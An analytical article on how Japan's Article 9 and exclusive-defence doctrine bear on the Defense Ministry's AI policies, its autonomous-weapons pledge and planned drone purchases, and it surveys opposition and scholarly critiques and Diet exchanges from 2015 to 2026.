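# Opposition parties and Article 9 critics on AI weapons for Japan's Self-Defense Forces

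## Article 9, exclusive defence and the Defense Ministry's rules on AI

Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, operates under a constitution that renounces war. Since 2024, the Defense Ministry has published documents on how the forces may use artificial intelligence (AI), for purposes ranging from office work to finding targets and advising commanders. Critics of these plans include three opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japanese Communist Party and the Social Democratic Party, as well as constitutional critics outside parliament. Some want to ban every military use of AI, while others would accept it under rules. The dispute is about both old law on when Japan may use force and the ministry's AI policy, which is still changing.

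### The constitution and the use of force

In the first paragraph of Article 9 of the 1947 constitution, the Japanese people renounce war as a sovereign right, and the threat or use of force as a means of settling international disputes. The second paragraph bans land, sea and air forces and any other "war potential", and denies the state the right of belligerency.

Read literally, the second paragraph of Article 9 seems to rule out an army. Successive governments have argued, however, that the article does not take away every state's right to defend itself, so Japan may keep the minimum force that self-defence requires, and that a force of that size is not "war potential" in the article's sense. Many constitutional scholars have disputed this. Even if the argument is accepted, what Japan may keep depends largely on the meaning of "minimum", which has no fixed measure and varies with what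 other countries can do.

The government allows the use of force only when three conditions are met. First, Japan must be under armed attack, or an armed attack on a country with close ties to Japan must threaten Japan's survival. Second, there must be no other suitable way to repel the attack and protect the population. Third, the force must be limited to the minimum necessary. The first condition covered only attacks on Japan until a cabinet decision in July 2014 expanded it, and security legislation followed in 2015.

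Exclusive defence (*senshu boei* in Japanese) is the policy that goes with this reading of the constitution. Japan may use force only after an armed attack has occurred, and may use only the minimum that self-defence requires. The policy also limits the arms that Japan holds in peacetime, so possessing a weapon can be enough to breach it. Japanese governments have long given intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers as examples of arms that the country may not have.

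In December 2022 the cabinet decided to acquire counterstrike capability, the ability to hit targets on an attacker's territory, which critics call enemy-base attack. The Government of Japan's *National Defense Strategy* (2022) argues that interception alone would become increasingly inadequate because missiles in the region had improved greatly and salvos large enough to overwhelm the defences had become practicable. Japan therefore needed to be able to strike back at an opponent that had fired missiles, to prevent further launches. The strategy cites a government statement of February 1956, under which hitting missile bases is within self-defence if no other means of defence exists. On this account, the constitution had always allowed the capability but earlier cabinets chose not to acquire it, and exclusive defence remains unchanged. Counterstrikes must meet the three conditions, and pre-emptive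 strikes, meaning strikes before any armed attack has occurred, remain barred. Applying these rules depends on establishing quickly and correctly that an attack has begun. The Defense Ministry's *防衛力抜本的強化の進捗と予算* (2026), a progress report on the buildup, lists the deployment of an upgraded Type 12 missile and the delivery of American Tomahawks in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

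Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Japan set out its position in a working paper to the United Nations in 2024. The Foreign Ministry (外務省) summary of that paper, *ＬＡＷＳ分野における新興技術に係る我が国国連提出作業文書 要約*, describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

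In the working paper, Japan holds that two groups of autonomous weapons should be internationally unacceptable, both to develop and to use. The first is weapons that nobody could use in accordance with international humanitarian law, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate. The second is fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, so that neither an appropriate level of human judgement nor a responsible chain of command can be assured. Other autonomous weapons would be lawful under restrictions, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of operation, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself. Japan also sees merit in autonomous weapons with human involvement, since they may reduce human error and save personnel.

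The definition of LAWS is wider than the class of weapons that Japan has renounced, and the difference matters for the government's later answers to its critics. For example, a commander might send a drone over a stretch of sea for two hours with instructions to attack only landing craft, and the drone might then find and hit one on its own. That drone fits the definition. Whether Japan has renounced it depends on whether the commander's earlier choices amount to an appropriate level of human judgement, and the Foreign Ministry's summary gives no threshold for that. One of the ministry's reasons for refusing full autonomy is that such weapons are "not necessarily" at a stage where compliance with humanitarian law is assured, and better technology could weaken that reason. Its second reason, that nobody may shift human responsibility onto a machine, does not depend on the state of the technology.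 Japan wants effective international rules, reached by consensus that includes the major military powers, and does not require them to be legally binding.

An uncrewed drone falls outside the definition of LAWS, however lethal it is, if a remote pilot watches the camera, picks the target and gives the order to fire. Its classification can change after purchase, though, because the same airframe may fly under a pilot's control or under software that selects targets.

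Command AI is software that merges intelligence and proposes targets or courses of action to a commander, who makes the decision. The Defense Science and Technology Board (防衛科学技術委員会, 2026), a Defense Ministry body whose report is not official ministry policy, describes the technology as fusing masses of information in real time, predicting how a situation will develop and suggesting what to do. Because the software does not fire weapons, a promise about fully autonomous weapons does not cover it, even if people attack a target that it found and ranked. This is one reason the planned purchase of command AI has become a separate dispute.

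### The 2024 basic policy

In its first AI policy, dated July 2024, the Defense Ministry (防衛省, 2024) presents AI as a possible answer to two problems, the faster pace of modern combat and a shrinking population to recruit from. It names seven fields to focus on: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analysing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity, and paperwork. It also encourages staff to try AI in other fields.

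Some of these uses, such as forecasting demand for spare parts, are harmless, but others come close to the use of force. In detection, the ministry wants AI to sort through radar tracks and satellite and aerial images, which people have so far done by hand. In command and control, the ministry's first AI policy already included using AI to help derive courses of action from surveillance data, improve targeting, and give commanders proposals in time for a quick decision. In unmanned systems, AI would steer the vehicle and choose its behaviour, with greater autonomy as the stated aim.

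The ministry's policy for every field is that AI supports human judgement and that humans must be involved. Its reasons are technical as well as ethical. By AI it mainly means machine learning, which derives rules from past data, and it accepts that such systems have limits in unprecedented situations and lose accuracy when the data they process in use differ from their training data. A war around Japan would presumably cause both problems at once. The policy doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough or at what point in an operation it must occur.

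In its chapter on research and development, the ministry repeats Japan's declaration that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It also promises guidelines for putting Japan's international commitments into practice. In a later chapter, the ministry adds that it will not research, develop or introduce equipment whose use international or domestic law prohibits. The declaration is weaker than a statute because a later cabinet could drop it without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. It also covers only development, whereas the UN working paper covers use as well.

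In *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (RSIS, 2025), a commentary for a school of international studies in Singapore, Defense Ministry official Tomida Haruka wrote in a personal capacity that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had drawn public attention to AI weapons and that the Diet had debated them. Tomida hoped that the policy's open commitment to keeping people involved would ease "unnecessary concerns". The parties have continued to ask questions in the Diet.

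### The 2025 guidelines on equipment research

The Defense Ministry issued the promised guidelines, *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), in June 2025. They set out how a project passes review and apply to research and development of equipment that contains AI. The ministry's examples include an unmanned surface vessel for combat support, unmanned ground vehicles, and AI for unmanned aircraft.

The office in charge first classifies its equipment by risk. Equipment is high-risk if the AI's output affects a function with destructive power. Low-risk equipment needs only a self-check. A high-risk project faces a legal and policy review, which determines whether it may go ahead. The project fails if the office cannot ensure compliance with international humanitarian law and other international and domestic law, or if it would produce a fully autonomous lethal weapon beyond human involvement. A technical review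 examines how the office manages risk. Its requirements include clear human responsibility, operators who properly understand the system, fairness, reliability, safety, and enough transparency for others to verify what the system does.

This procedure gives the 2024 declaration some force, because a project can now fail for not meeting it. But the review panels are inside the ministry, and although they can hear outside experts, the published overview gives the Diet no role. The overview also does not list exclusive defence as a separate test, so the constitution is considered only as part of domestic law. A long-range attack drone that complies with humanitarian law and keeps a person in the chain of command could pass without anyone asking whether Japan may own it.

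### The Defense AI Vision

In November 2026 the ministry published a new guiding document under the English title Defense AI Vision, which builds on the 2024 basic policy. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reports in *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), it has five principles:

1. Judgement and responsibility rest with human beings.
2. Use is responsible and follows law and rules.
3. Systems are safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
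4. The ministry secures the ability to go on using the technology and data it needs, continuously and on its own terms.
5. Adoption starts from the mission, happens quickly, and leads to further improvement.

The second principle repeats the 2024 declaration on fully autonomous lethal weapons almost word for word. Under the fourth, which covers suppliers, the ministry wants to be able to update, stop or replace a product by its own decision, but it does not insist that everything be Japanese.

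The larger change is that the ministry wants people to set an AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary, rather than merely check what it has produced. In 2024 the ministry mostly had in mind systems that answer a particular question. It now also expects AI agents, which connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within a given authority, and people cannot easily approve each step an agent takes.

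This can be read as a stricter rule or a looser one. People who check outputs easily slip into approving them automatically, and the ministry plans training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Setting limits in advance and watching the system at work may well give people more real control than checking outputs does. But a person who supervises and can intervene need not have approved a particular output before it takes effect. The ministry rejects the looser reading for command and control. It does not aim for command in which AI makes the decisions, and final command and responsibility stay with people. It has not yet specified where in a given mission people will supervise the system. Nihon Jiji Shimbun expects later implementation plans to settle this and to provide budgets and dates, which the Vision also lacks.

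### What the government plans to buy

The purchases are moving faster than the rules. The ministry is considering buying some 52,000 unmanned systems over the five years from fiscal 2027, according to *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*, a Kyodo news agency report carried by Japan Today. About 50,000 would be aircraft, including some 10,000 long-range ones for attacking targets on the ground, around 1,300 for use against ships and about 7,500 for gathering intelligence. The report does not give a purpose for the remaining aircraft, which number more than 30,000. The other systems would be about 200 underwater vehicles, more than 30 surface craft and about 1,200 ground vehicles, according to CCTV News' *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026), a hostile account from Chinese state television whose aircraft figures match Kyodo's.

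Citing unnamed sources, Kyodo reported that a preliminary September draft of the Defense Buildup Program put the cost of AI and unmanned systems at about 7 trillion yen, six times the amount in the current plan. The program is one of three security documents that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet wants to revise by the end of 2026. The cabinet had not adopted the revisions by 4 December, when Yicai's *日本下周就修订安保三文件汇总意见* (2026) relayed Japanese reports of a target date of 18 December. The numbers may still fall. Official estimates for total defence spending over five years were 70 to 80 trillion yen at the time of the draft, but by early December the government was proposing just under 60 trillion, as China News Service's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026) reports from Kyodo. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, considered that too little.

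AI and unmanned systems head a list of nine priorities in the Defense Ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, *防衛力の変革に向けた予算* (2026). A few days later, the ministry published its analysis of the US-Israeli war with Iran. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry concluded that combining AI with large numbers of drones has become an established way of fighting, and that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the American military in decision-making speed. Neither Kyodo nor CCTV reports how many of the 52,000 systems would select their own targets.

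## Whether AI-enabled targeting fits exclusive defence

Article 9 and the policy of exclusive defence restrict when Japan may use force, how much it may use and which arms it may hold. These limits predate any software that could select a target, and Article 9 contains nothing about how weapons find their targets, so critics who invoke the limits against AI have to explain how they apply to it. They argue that targeting at machine speed pushes Japan towards striking first, that wide missile strikes on AI-selected targets exceed the minimum necessary force, and that nobody can trust a system that misidentifies people or places to stay within that minimum. How many of these arguments a scholar needs depends on how that scholar reads Article 9.

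### The schools of interpretation

Aso Tamon's (麻生) doctoral thesis at Waseda University, *憲法9条学説の現代的展開*, sets out three main readings of Article 9. Some scholars think the first paragraph alone renounces every war, because even a defensive war is in some sense a means of settling an international dispute. Others read the phrase about settling international disputes in its older legal sense, which covered only wars of aggression, but conclude that the second paragraph denies Japan the forces it would need for a defensive war. Aso, citing the constitutional scholar Higuchi Yoichi, treats this as the prevailing view. A smaller group holds that the second paragraph bans only forces meant for aggression, so Japan may arm to defend itself. The government's doctrine matches none of these exactly, because the government accepts the full ban on "war potential" but argues that a minimum force falls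 below that level.

Shimizu Masahiko (2021), in *憲法の視点から考える敵基地攻撃論の問題点*, cites a 2015 survey that gives a rough idea of how constitutional scholars view the Self-Defense Forces. Of 286 scholars, 162 called the forces unconstitutional, 73 called them constitutional, and 51 were unsure or gave another answer. The news organisation behind the survey did not publish the figures, and Shimizu does not name it.

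Shimizu, a constitutional scholar who also campaigns in defence of Article 9, is among those who read its first paragraph as renouncing every war. They argue that if the forces are unconstitutional, strikes on enemy bases are too. On this view, a drone with a remote pilot is as unlawful as one that picks its own targets, and greater accuracy or human control could not make either lawful. When CCTV News reported in August 2026 on the plan to bring American AI into Japan's command system, it interviewed Kimura Akira, an emeritus professor at Kagoshima University, who called the country's three security documents unconstitutional and said the constitution provides for no army at all. His objection did not depend on AI, and none of his quoted remarks were about it.

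Aso defends the strict reading on historical grounds, arguing that modern Japan always justified its imperial expeditions as self-defence and so has a reason other countries lack to give up even defensive force. The constitutional scholar Hasebe Yasuo has objected that refusing to fight no matter what an attacker does is a personal ethic, which a constitutional state may not impose as policy, and that a power vacuum would invite invasion. Aso answers that states deal with one another repeatedly, so betrayal is not always the best strategy, and suggests organised civilian resistance as a longer-term possibility. None of these arguments depends on whether weapons use AI.

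Anyone who accepts minimum self-defence has a harder task because they must show that AI changes something. Shimizu's article helps here because its second half argues from the government's reading of Article 9. The article predates Japan's adoption of counterstrike capability and does not discuss AI, so applying its reasoning to targeting software is an inference from the older debate.

### Speed and the start of an attack

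Exclusive defence requires an armed attack to come first, but on the government's account an attack can begin before any missile has struck. Shimizu quotes Fukuda Yasuo, then chief cabinet secretary, who told a Diet committee in May 2002 that if a country had announced an attack on Japan and begun fuelling its missiles, the attack could count as having begun. In January 2003 Ishiba Shigeru, then head of the Defense Agency, gave a similar answer about a hypothetical case in which North Korea vowed to reduce Tokyo to ashes and stood its missiles upright.

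Both answers make the legality of a strike depend on judging another country's intentions. A country may fuel a missile as a threat or for an exercise, and if Japan mistakes this for an attack and strikes, Japan has started the war. Shimizu contrasts this with the government's 1954 conditions, which required an actual attack on Japan that anybody could verify. The judgement about intentions would probably fall to the National Security Council, a small group of ministers, and the 2013 secrecy law could keep the evidence for it from the Diet and the public.

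AI could make an early strike practicable. A mobile launcher may leave its hiding place, fire and move on before analysts have compared the satellite images. Software that merges those images with other intelligence in seconds could locate the launcher while there is still time to hit it. A cabinet that once had to wait for the launch would now have to decide whether to act on a warning, and each minute of deliberation would reduce the chance of success. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, makes part of this connection in *「敵基地攻撃」にＡＩ活用*. It reports that the Defense Ministry wants to use AI in command to strengthen "enemy-base attack", a capability that, in the paper's view, includes first strikes. Shimizu is more careful and calls it inaccurate to equate enemy-base attack with first strikes, since Japan could also hit a base after its missiles had landed. The speed objection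 therefore applies mainly to Japan's opening strike, because a faster reply breaks no rule about timing once an attack is plainly under way.

Shimizu mentions an estimate of about 200 North Korean mobile launchers. Suppose software checked each one daily and wrongly reported launch preparations in one check out of a thousand. It would produce about 73 false alarms a year, and in a year of peace every alarm would be false. Analysts would look for corroboration, and a single report would be unlikely to lead to war. In a crisis, however, hostile statements and troop movements would make the same false alarm seem far more plausible.

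The government can reply that software does not decide whether an attack has begun. Ishiba said that ordering the forces into action was a matter for the government of the day, and pre-emptive strikes remain barred. A cabinet with better information may also hold back because it can see that a feared launch is only an exercise. Speed also has uses that involve no strike abroad. The Defense Science and Technology Board, a Defense Ministry advisory body, argues that merging information quickly now decides the outcome when missiles and drones arrive together in large numbers.

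These are good answers to the claim that AI makes first strikes inevitable, but they are weaker on the quality of the decision. QOSHE's *When war moves at machine speed, politics must not fall behind* (2026), a reposted newspaper column on AI in war generally, asks whether leaders can "still think slowly enough" to control the machines. A cabinet may keep the formal power to decide but have no time to examine the software's output. The speed argument therefore seems to show only that AI would make compliance with the legal rule harder to check, without changing the rule itself.

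### Wide strikes and the minimum necessary

The daily newspaper Tokyo Shimbun argued in an editorial of 5 September 2026 that AI targeting breaches the limit on the amount of force. According to CCTV News, whose paraphrase may add its own emphasis, the editorial argued that using AI to locate targets and then launching missiles at an opponent over a wide area cannot be called minimum self-defence. The editorial appeared days after the ministry's budget request. In that request, Tokyo sought cheaper unmanned weapons and faster battlefield decisions, Yamaguchi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China*.

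The argument, as relayed, does not make clear whether the objection is to the AI or to the breadth of the strikes. Whether hitting hundreds of sites across another country exceeds what Japan needs to stop an attack does not depend on whether staff officers or software chose the sites. The government could add that the minimum necessary force grows with the attack, so a large salvo may justify a large reply.

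AI can still matter by making wide strikes feasible. A staff that can prepare ten targets a day can attack only so many, whatever the law allows, and software removes that limit. The government's 1956 statement concerned missile bases, but later proposals were broader. Shimizu notes that an August 2020 paper by the governing Liberal Democratic Party referred to stopping missiles "within the opponent's territory", not only at bases, and warns that damage beyond the bases could bring further attacks on Japan. A program that ranks targets could easily extend the list from launchers to depots, bridges and headquarters, which all contribute something to the next launch.

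Defenders of the technology expect greater precision to reduce the force Japan needs. Terauchi's *ガザ攻撃における AI 意思決定支援システムの運用とその様相* (2026), a paper for the Defense Ministry's research institute on Israeli systems in Gaza, cites research according to which such software can weigh a target's location, the effect of different weapons, harm to civilians and the rules of engagement. It also notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross does not oppose new military technology as such. Japan took a broadly similar position in its April 2025 working paper to the United Nations, arguing that states should understand both the merits and the risks of military AI and weigh humanitarian and security concerns together.

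Precision reduces the force used on each target, but the constitutional limit concerns the total force Japan uses. If better targeting halved the number of missiles needed for each site while the software found five times as many sites, Japan would fire two and a half times as many missiles. Whether that happened would depend on the people setting the target list. The editorial's warning about a likely use of AI therefore holds, but it does not show that AI targeting must exceed the minimum.

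It is also hard to show that anything exceeds the minimum. Urata Ichiro (2018), in *自衛隊加憲論と政府解釈*, argues that the doctrine has always both restrained military force and justified it. In June 1955 the government changed its formula of December 1954 from "necessary and appropriate" force to "minimum" force. One explanation is that the Japanese word for "appropriate" might suggest a considerable amount. But the cabinet of the day still judges what is militarily necessary, and governments have repeatedly cited exclusive defence as a reassurance while expanding the forces, for example when they abandoned the spending ceiling of 1% of national product in 1986. A government could use a list of targets that software has labelled necessary for the same purpose. Urata was not writing about AI and does not draw that conclusion, but little in the doctrine would prevent such use.

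### Mistaken targets

The editorial also objected that AI makes mistakes. According to CCTV News, it cited the use of AI to choose targets in Iran and Gaza, and reports that an American system's error may have led to the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, with many civilian casualties. The editorial said that tolerating attacks on civilians that risk breaking international law was unacceptable.

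The duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians comes from international humanitarian law, not Article 9, and binds every country, including those with no such article. For instance, Kurosaki Masahiro (2022), in *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制*, examines the research and use of autonomous weapons entirely as a question of international law. The Defense Ministry's 2025 guidelines also address humanitarian law. They tie research on AI equipment to the rules that forces attack only military objectives and take precautions to limit harm to civilians, with appropriate human involvement.

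Some errors bear directly on the constitution. If software mistakes a neutral country's ship for an enemy's and Japan sinks it, Japan has used force against a state that attacked nobody. That breaks the first of the three conditions, however few people die. A mistaken report that an attack has begun has the same effect on a larger scale. Exclusive defence is stricter about such errors than the law of armed conflict because it also governs whether Japan may fight a particular country at all.

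People make these mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with tired officers working from the same blurred images. If the software errs less often, banning it would produce more unlawful strikes. But an average error rate does not show how errors repeat. Officers tend to make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one program can recur wherever the forces use it, possibly many times before anyone notices. Japan would also have unusually little evidence of a system's reliability. Machine-learning systems tend to lose accuracy in conditions unlike their training data, and the Self-Defense Forces have no war of their own from which to collect such data. The case for trusting a system therefore has to come from trials on the particular task, and an error rate from Ukraine or Iran would be weak evidence for or against it.

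### The test for offensive weapons

Exclusive defence also limits what Japan may own, but the government's test gives critics little basis for excluding AI weapons before they are used. The 2020 defence white paper, as quoted by Shimizu, says Japan may never hold weapons whose performance suits them solely to the devastating destruction of another country's territory. This rule excludes intercontinental missiles. For any other weapon, the test is whether owning it would push Japan's total strength above the minimum.

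The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. Japan Press Weekly, an English-language publication linked to the Japanese Communist Party, objects that Japan's new missiles, with planned ranges of 1,000 and 3,000 kilometres, can reach the Chinese mainland and the Korean peninsula and would make the country an offensive military power. But the ban does not cover these missiles, because a missile that can reach a city can also hit a warship or a launcher.

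The test concerns range and destructive power because it comes from the ban on war potential, which governs what Japan may possess. A neighbour has the same reason to fear a missile whether an officer or a program chose its target. Human control of a weapon falls under the rules on its use, which apply later. The results can look odd, since a short-range drone that finds and attacks targets on its own passes easily, while an intercontinental missile fails even if the cabinet must approve each launch.

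Critics have two better arguments within the same doctrine. The first concerns total strength, since AI, satellites and long-range missiles are more powerful together than apart. CCTV News reports, for example, that the ministry plans an AI satellite to process other satellites' data in orbit, which would make long-range missiles more effective in a counterstrike. The second relies on the defence minister's answer in March 1959 that the constitution did not intend Japan to hold, in peacetime, weapons that pose an offensive threat to other countries. This standard is considerably stricter, because a missile can pose such a threat without being useful only for devastation. Shimizu, however, reads the 1959 answer as a policy for its day, which left room to acquire such weapons if circumstances changed, and the government now says they have. The argument from total strength is more promising,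 but without an agreed measure of the minimum, the cabinet would still judge what exceeds it.

### Three cases

Automatic interception of incoming missiles is the easiest case for the government to justify. The attack has clearly begun, the interceptor destroys the missile without striking foreign soil, and a crew may have too little time to approve each shot. Speed helps Japan wait for an attack and survive it, as exclusive defence requires. An interceptor could still hit an airliner, so the ministry needs reliable identification and a crew able to stop the system. Scholars who reject all armed force would also reject the interceptor, but the three arguments about AI give anyone else little reason to.

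Anti-ship drones in Japanese waters are harder to judge. The Defense Ministry is spending 100.1 billion yen in fiscal 2026 on unmanned systems for SHIELD, a layered coastal defence it intends to complete during fiscal 2027. In a March 2026 briefing, the ministry cites Ukraine's use of cheap, expendable drones to destroy Russian warships and bombers. An anti-ship drone used against an invasion fleet fits exclusive defence well because it operates near the coast, does limited damage and passes the offensive-weapons test.

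The difficulties arise at the moment of the strike. A foreign ship that enters Japanese waters has not necessarily begun an armed attack, so a drone sent on a precautionary patrol could fire on a vessel that should be left to the coast guard. The need for force can also end while the drone is in the air, because the fleet has turned back or the governments have agreed a ceasefire. A remote pilot would hear of this, but an autonomous drone without a radio link would carry on. Limits on the area, duration and type of target reduce both risks, and Japan has already proposed them among its restrictions for lawful autonomous weapons. Exclusive defence is therefore a reason to keep these limits tight, but hardly a reason to reject the drone.

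The objections are strongest when Japan uses AI to choose targets for a counterstrike after an attack on an ally alone. If a country fires on American forces elsewhere in the region without hitting Japan, the three conditions still allow Japan to launch a counterstrike when the attack threatens its own survival. International law accepts the defence of an ally already under attack, so such a strike need not be legally pre-emptive, but the other country would see Japan as having fired first. Shimizu finds the survival condition too subjective because ministers decide which countries count as close and when a danger to Japan's survival is clear.

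AI makes two of these judgements harder to check. Much of the evidence would probably come from the ally, already sorted by its software, at a time when the Japanese ministry wants to keep pace with American decision-making. The minimum, in this case, is whatever Japan needs for its own survival, which may be much less than its ally needs to win. Software that ranks targets by their value to a joint campaign would therefore apply the wrong standard, even if its rankings were very accurate. Human planners in a joint headquarters might make the same mistake, but a Japanese commander could ask them why a bridge 800 kilometres away was on the list. To check a program's choices in the same way, the ministry would need to know what its designers told it to optimise, and be able to change it.

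## Diet questions on autonomous weapons and how the opposition parties differ

When members of the Diet ask about AI weapons, ministers usually reply that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The three opposition parties seem to have done little to obtain that pledge. A Japanese ambassador first made it at an arms-control meeting in Geneva in May 2014, and the Diet members known to have raised the subject over the next five years came from parties of the centre and right.

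### The questions of 2015 to 2019

*International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)* (Akimoto 2019) lists six Diet members who asked about autonomous weapons between April 2015 and April 2019. Hamada Kazuyuki of the small Party for Future Generations was the first. On 14 April 2015, he asked how Japan would approach a meeting of experts then under way in Geneva. Kiuchi Minoru, state minister for foreign affairs, answered that countries needed to reach an understanding through expert discussion. Defense Minister Nakatani Gen added that the ministry would keep studying unmanned systems, which could relieve troops of surveillance and bomb disposal. Neither answer, as Akimoto reports them, included the pledge, although Japan's delegates repeated it in Geneva that week.

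On 5 December 2017, State Minister for Foreign Affairs Sato Masahisa told the Diet that Japan had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. He was replying to Inoguchi Kuniko, a Liberal Democrat and former disarmament ambassador, who wanted a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems. On 1 December, Kushida Seiichi of the Japan Innovation Party had raised the matter in an education committee, where the minister expressed support for international regulation of military AI.

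Toyama Kiyohiko of Komeito, then the Liberal Democrats' coalition partner, was the most persistent questioner, coming back to the subject three times in 2018. When he mentioned an AI-equipped machine gun that South Korea had placed in the demilitarised zone, Foreign Minister Kono Taro ruled out weapons "out of human control". Oguma Shinji of the Party of Hope worried that robots might be unable to follow international guidelines on sparing schools in wartime. In April 2019 Wakamatsu Kaneshige, also of Komeito, argued that Japan should lead on regulation as the only country to have suffered nuclear attack.

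Akimoto concludes that a legal ban had bipartisan support. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from six members, not all of whom wanted a ban. Komeito's proposal of March 2019 asked for a political declaration or a code of conduct, neither of them legally binding. None of the six sat for the Constitutional Democrats (founded only in October 2017), the Communists or the Social Democrats. The account may be incomplete, so those parties may also have raised the issue, but it shows that concern about LAWS was not limited to the left. Article 9 appears in the study mainly as Akimoto's own explanation of the mood, while the members mostly invoked ethics, humanitarian law and the memory of the atomic bombs.

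### What "fully" leaves out

The government's promise has narrowed since February 2018, when Defense Minister Onodera Itsunori told Toyama that the ministry had no plans to develop LAWS. The present formula, which Japan's disarmament delegation repeated in a January 2025 summary, adds the word "fully". Under the broad definition of LAWS that Japan adopted in 2024, Onodera's answer would rule out far more than the government now intends. But he also said that no agreed definition existed, so it would be unfair to hold him to a later one.

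Akimoto sets out a Human Rights Watch classification that divides weapons into three groups: those that select a target but fire only on a human command, those that fire on their own while an operator watches and can override them, and those that need no human input. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the second and third groups, but Japan's pledge plainly covers only the third.

The government has a respectable reason for drawing the line there, since a pledge as broad as the campaigners' definition would have covered missile defences that Japan already had. Akimoto lists the Aegis system on warships, the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile among the supervised weapons, and Japan operates all three. They are among the easiest weapons to reconcile with exclusive defence.

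But the same word also leaves room for much newer machines. In a 2025 presentation, the Air Systems Research Center, part of the Defense Ministry's acquisition agency, described its work on AI for combat drones. In a crewed fighter, the pilot monitors the surroundings, the position of friendly aircraft and the state of the plane, and operates the flight controls and the mission system. In the planned drone, software would do this and make air combat decisions at least as well as a pilot. The center also requires the AI to cooperate properly with people, so a human in another aircraft might assign the task and then leave the fighting to the drone. If the government counts assigning the task as human involvement, the pledge does not cover the drone. The ministry lists its research on AI for unmanned aircraft as running from fiscal 2022 to 2027.

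The choice between human "control" and human "involvement" therefore matters. In August 2018 Japanese delegates in Geneva called for "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners also use. The 2025 summary calls for human "involvement" and an appropriate level of judgement. "Control" suggests that a person can still change what happens, while "involvement" could include someone who only set the drone's task an hour earlier.

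### A statement, a law or a treaty

The government's pledge on autonomous weapons is a statement of what it intends at present. The pledge has lasted more than twelve years and several prime ministers, and since 2025 the ministry's guidelines have allowed research projects that conflict with it to be stopped. But it has no firmer legal footing than Japan's earlier restraint on counterstrike capability, which cabinets declined to acquire for decades until a single cabinet decision ended that restraint in December 2022. Shinohara Go, speaking for the Constitutional Democrats in the lower house in April 2023, described the decision as a major turn away from a very restrained postwar policy.

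A statute would have to define its terms, but a determined majority in the Diet could still repeal the ban. A treaty would be harder to leave and would also bind other countries, which matters to a government worried about accepting limits that others don't. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to seek a report on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan's disarmament delegation lists the G7 among the supporters, Russia and India among the opponents, and China and Israel among those abstaining. In his August 2024 report, the Secretary-General repeated a call for a binding instrument by 2026.

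Japan prefers to work by consensus within the conventional weapons convention, but Akimoto points out that this lets the United States or Russia block any new protocol. Consensus has worked before, since the convention banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. States adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons by vote instead, with 122 in favour in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

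According to Akimoto, Japan was also cautious because the government feared that a ban would hold back civilian robotics and the country's own defence technology, which draw on the same research. For a critic whose chief concern is Article 9, though, a treaty would still be useful even if China and the United States ignored it, because it would bind Japan.

### The AI promotion law of 2025

The pledge faced its most direct challenge when the Diet debated a bill to promote AI, though the bill had little to do with weapons. In its outline of the bill, the government argued that the public was uneasy and that Japan was falling behind, with about $0.7 billion of private investment in AI in 2023 against $67.2 billion in the United States. The bill set up a headquarters of the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, to write a national plan. It also described AI as important to the economy, society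 and national security, and the Communists focused their challenge on the reference to national security.

The details of the exchanges come from the JCP's side. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), Shiokawa Tetsuya raised the matter in the lower-house Cabinet Committee in April. Japan and the United States had agreed in December 2023 to joint research on AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly with next-generation fighters. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since shown a concept for such aircraft carrying offensive weapons. Kegoya Masanori, a deputy director general at the Defense Ministry, replied that nobody had yet decided what the drones would be able to do.

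Shiokawa then turned to an American drone that the US Air Force had classed as a fighter in March. Shiokawa said that its AI pilot performs tasks such as selecting targets under only rough human instructions, and that a country with Article 9 should have no part in developing such technology. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for science and technology policy, who had answered the Diet's first question on LAWS ten years earlier, gave the usual pledge. Shiokawa replied that the issue was "not just about fully autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapons, and that the government should renounce military AI altogether.

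Kiuchi's reply did not address Shiokawa's question. Shiokawa had described an aircraft that chooses targets within instructions people give it, and a promise about machines that operate without any human involvement does not cover such an aircraft. Kegoya's answer was more relevant, because it is hard to judge a weapon whose functions are undecided. But that is also the stage at which the ministry could most easily accommodate a restriction.

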